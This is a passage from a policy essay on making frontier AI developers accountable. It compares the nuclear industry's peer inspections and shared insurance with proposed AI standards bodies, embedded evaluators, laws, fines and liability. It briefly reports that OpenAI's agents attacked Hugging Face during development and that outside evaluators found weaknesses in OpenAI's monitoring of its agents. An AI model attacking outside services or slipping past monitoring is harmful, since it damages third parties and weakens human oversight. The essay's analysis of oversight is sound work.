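The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which runs the nuclear industry's peer inspections, had much stronger backing. The companies had good reason to take part because public support for nuclear energy had fallen from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*.

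Nuclear operators also stand to lose money from accidents at one another's plants. Under federal insurance terms published on eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, every covered operator must pay a share when an accident at any covered reactor costs more than the basic insurance pays. For example, if an accident left $4.5 billion to pay and 90 reactors had equal shares (invented figures), operators would owe $50 million per reactor. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to want careless operators inspected.

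Insurers add to the pressure. Devanney, a critic of the federal nuclear regulator, claims that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. One mutual insurer, NEIL, provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). It has a panel of nuclear engineers who help members prevent losses (InsuranceNewsNet, *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*).

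The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also shut a plant down. By the time King and Lenox wrote, the institute had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The institute's inspectors didn't need to punish plants themselves, because they could report them to a regulator that would.

AI developers share some of these conditions. There are only a few leading companies, and an accident at one could damage them all. But AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, whereas regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities. No developer has to pay when a rival's model does damage. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies disasters at the University of Bath, writes in Live Science that a model's weights are easier to hide than a nuclear plant. No American agency has clear power to stop a dangerous model.

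### A standards body without a government behind it

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had proposed in July that an American organization test the most powerful models before release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, since the tests would need expensive experts and computing power.

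Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models and reporting accidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies haven't said what it could do to a member that ignored it.

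The comparison with FINRA is generous, because FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Stan reports that the AI companies also wanted federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. As recently as July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and government might soon agree on such a body.

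Without a government behind it, the authority would resemble early Responsible Care more than the nuclear institute. It might also struggle to punish anyone, because antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another. King and Lenox gave this as one reason for the chemical association's weakness. Smaller developers worry instead that the authority will be strong enough to hurt them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

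### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators make it more likely that someone will notice a danger or a broken promise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests on a finished model aren't enough. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during development, so a test shortly before release would have come too late. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and an outsider can't judge those by talking to the model. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in concluding that embedded evaluators are necessary, but the Hugging Face example is a good one.

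OpenAI and Anthropic have both given outside evaluators access, on quite different terms. Details of four arrangements appear in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* and Mowshowitz's (2026) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

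| Arrangement | Access | What the public learns | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | One researcher from each, with an escort, for three weeks | A broad summary, with redactions that the evaluators couldn't disclose | CNA |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six researchers, with access close to an employee's | METR's own reports, which Anthropic can't block. METR can describe and criticize any redactions | UA.News |
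| Accenture at Anthropic, announced in autumn 2026 | Comparable to an employee's, and Anthropic pays | Not settled when Anthropic announced it | Tom's Guide |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | Two reports. OpenAI can redact secrets, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Mowshowitz |

OpenAI also signed agreements in November with METR and two other organizations, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo, for example, can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A company could use that rule to delay an awkward finding, though Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI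 has refused to confirm something.

The evaluators find problems and publish criticism. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood discovered several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it cited a staff survey that was too weak as evidence. Anthropic still gave METR access five months later, and METR has since published reviews of two sections of the next risk report.

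But evaluators depend on the company's continued goodwill. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the several developers it covered. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that a company could have left the process silently at any time. If a developer with something to hide can withdraw without anyone knowing, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is.

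An evaluator who finds a serious danger can't stop the release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

Google, Meta and xAI do not seem to have admitted evaluators on comparable terms. But on 3 December the six signatories of the White House accord, which include all three, promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These dates come from *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), in which Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports a White House statement. Anthropic and OpenAI had also joined six governments in signing the Paris call, a declaration that commits companies to some independent testing and to shutting down systems that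 go badly wrong. Google and Meta did not sign it, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

### What the law requires

Employees see more than any visitor, so protecting those who report dangers also makes discovery more likely. When OpenAI dropped its lifelong ban on criticism in 2024, former staff no longer risked their shares by speaking out, but current staff could still lose their jobs. California's SB 53 protects some current employees. It forbids developers to retaliate against those who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

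The California law mainly protects staff whose job is managing these risks, and it doesn't generally cover talking to reporters or outside researchers. So it might not have helped the three researchers OpenAI fired in October, even if their account is right.

Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary from November 2026, describes the American rules in the table. The last row gives the European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

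| Place | What developers must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Similar duties under the RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Undergo a yearly independent audit of compliance | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Connecticut | Give staff a way to report risks, and protect whistleblowers | Adopted |
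| US Congress | Proposals include audits, tests before release and powers to shut systems down | None is law |
| European Union | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

Most of the American duties make a company's conduct easier to see but do little to make misconduct expensive. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic earned that much in about eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. The bad publicity from a fine may cost a developer more than the fine itself.

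Under European law, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model that poses serious risks or withdraw it from the European market. This takes part of the decision away from the developer but doesn't stop it from using the model internally in the United States.

### What a 3% fine would deter

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so its largest possible fine would be about $2.0 billion. By the earlier rough estimate, breaking the rules to release a model three months sooner would bring in $2.3 billion to $3.4 billion, which is more than that fine.

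The comparison is very uncertain. The earlier estimate assumed that a delay would cost Anthropic 25% of its revenue from recent models. If it cost only 10%, the early release would bring in $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion, less than the maximum fine. Also, only part of that revenue would be profit, while the whole fine would come out of profit.

Other uncertainties weaken the fine. The Commission must base it on revenue from the previous financial year, and Anthropic has been growing extremely fast. Its 145% growth in the second quarter of 2026 implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first. If no quarter of 2025 was better than that, its 2025 revenue was at most $19 billion, and a fine imposed in 2026 couldn't exceed about $570 million. The company also has to multiply the fine by the chance of receiving it, so a $2.0 billion fine with a one-in-four chance counts as only $500 million. Evaluators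 and whistleblowers raise that chance, so fines deter more when people inside the company can report a breach.

The same 3% fine would hurt Google more because it would apply to all of its parent company's revenue, most of which comes from advertising, regardless of how much the model earned.

### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits make an accident more expensive for the company that caused it, but a company can't pay more than it owns. The nuclear industry's shared insurance suggests a partial solution. Suppose an AI accident does $1 trillion of damage and the developer responsible can pay only $100 billion. If each of its four main rivals had to add $50 billion, the victims would collect $300 billion. The company at fault would lose no more than before, since it would already have lost everything. But each rival would have a reason to inspect that company beforehand, because an accident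 there could cost the rival $50 billion.

No such arrangement exists for AI, and it would be hard to set up. Shavell thought that for compulsory insurance to work, insurers needed to know how careful the insured party is, and NEIL's engineers can judge this at nuclear plants. An AI insurer might be able to judge a developer's care from evaluators' reports, but it would still have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a price.

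Courts can already hear claims under ordinary liability law, and a White House task force is considering how existing laws could hold AI companies accountable, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several developers for possible unfair or deceptive practices. If the commission treated false public claims about safety as deception, companies would have more reason to keep their written promises, or to make vaguer ones.

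### Who checks the checkers

An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. METR accepts no payment for its work, but it does accept free access to models, which a company could withdraw.

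Someone other than the developers could choose and pay the auditors, for example from a fund to which every large developer had to contribute. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposed similar protections for companies' own safety teams. He wanted boards to approve the teams' members, rules to protect those members from dismissal, and separate funding for their pay. He took the idea from agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose leaders the president can't easily remove. The same protections would also suit outside auditors.

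Outside checkers may also have too little expertise or too few people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Big banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners. Governments are short of experts too, since AI companies pay far more. But a regulator doesn't have to understand a model as well as its builders do. In the nuclear case, industry experts did the inspection and the regulator acted on their findings. The regulator needs enough expertise to recognize a poor report, which takes fewer people than writing one.

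Secrecy is a harder problem. CNA reports that developers worry evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and a published weakness could help an attacker. An evaluator can publish its conclusion and withhold the details, as METR can at Anthropic, but readers must then trust the evaluator about evidence they can't see. That is still better than trusting the company, provided the evaluator has no stake in the conclusion and can say when the company withheld something.

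The most serious objection to letting officials block a model is that they might do so for other reasons, such as its maker having criticized the president or refused a military contract. The Department of War's treatment of Anthropic shows that this fear is realistic. The law could require officials to publish their evidence and persuade a judge, as Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have done. But courts are slow. For example, the dispute over Anthropic's supply-chain label began in February 2026 and was still going on in the autumn. A model blocked for that long would lose much of its commercial value.

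Officials could also make the opposite mistake and approve a dangerous model because they wanted to beat China or liked the company that built it. The developer could then cite the government's approval if something went wrong. Judges can't do much about an approval that nobody challenges, so evaluators would need the right to publish their findings even when the government had approved the model.
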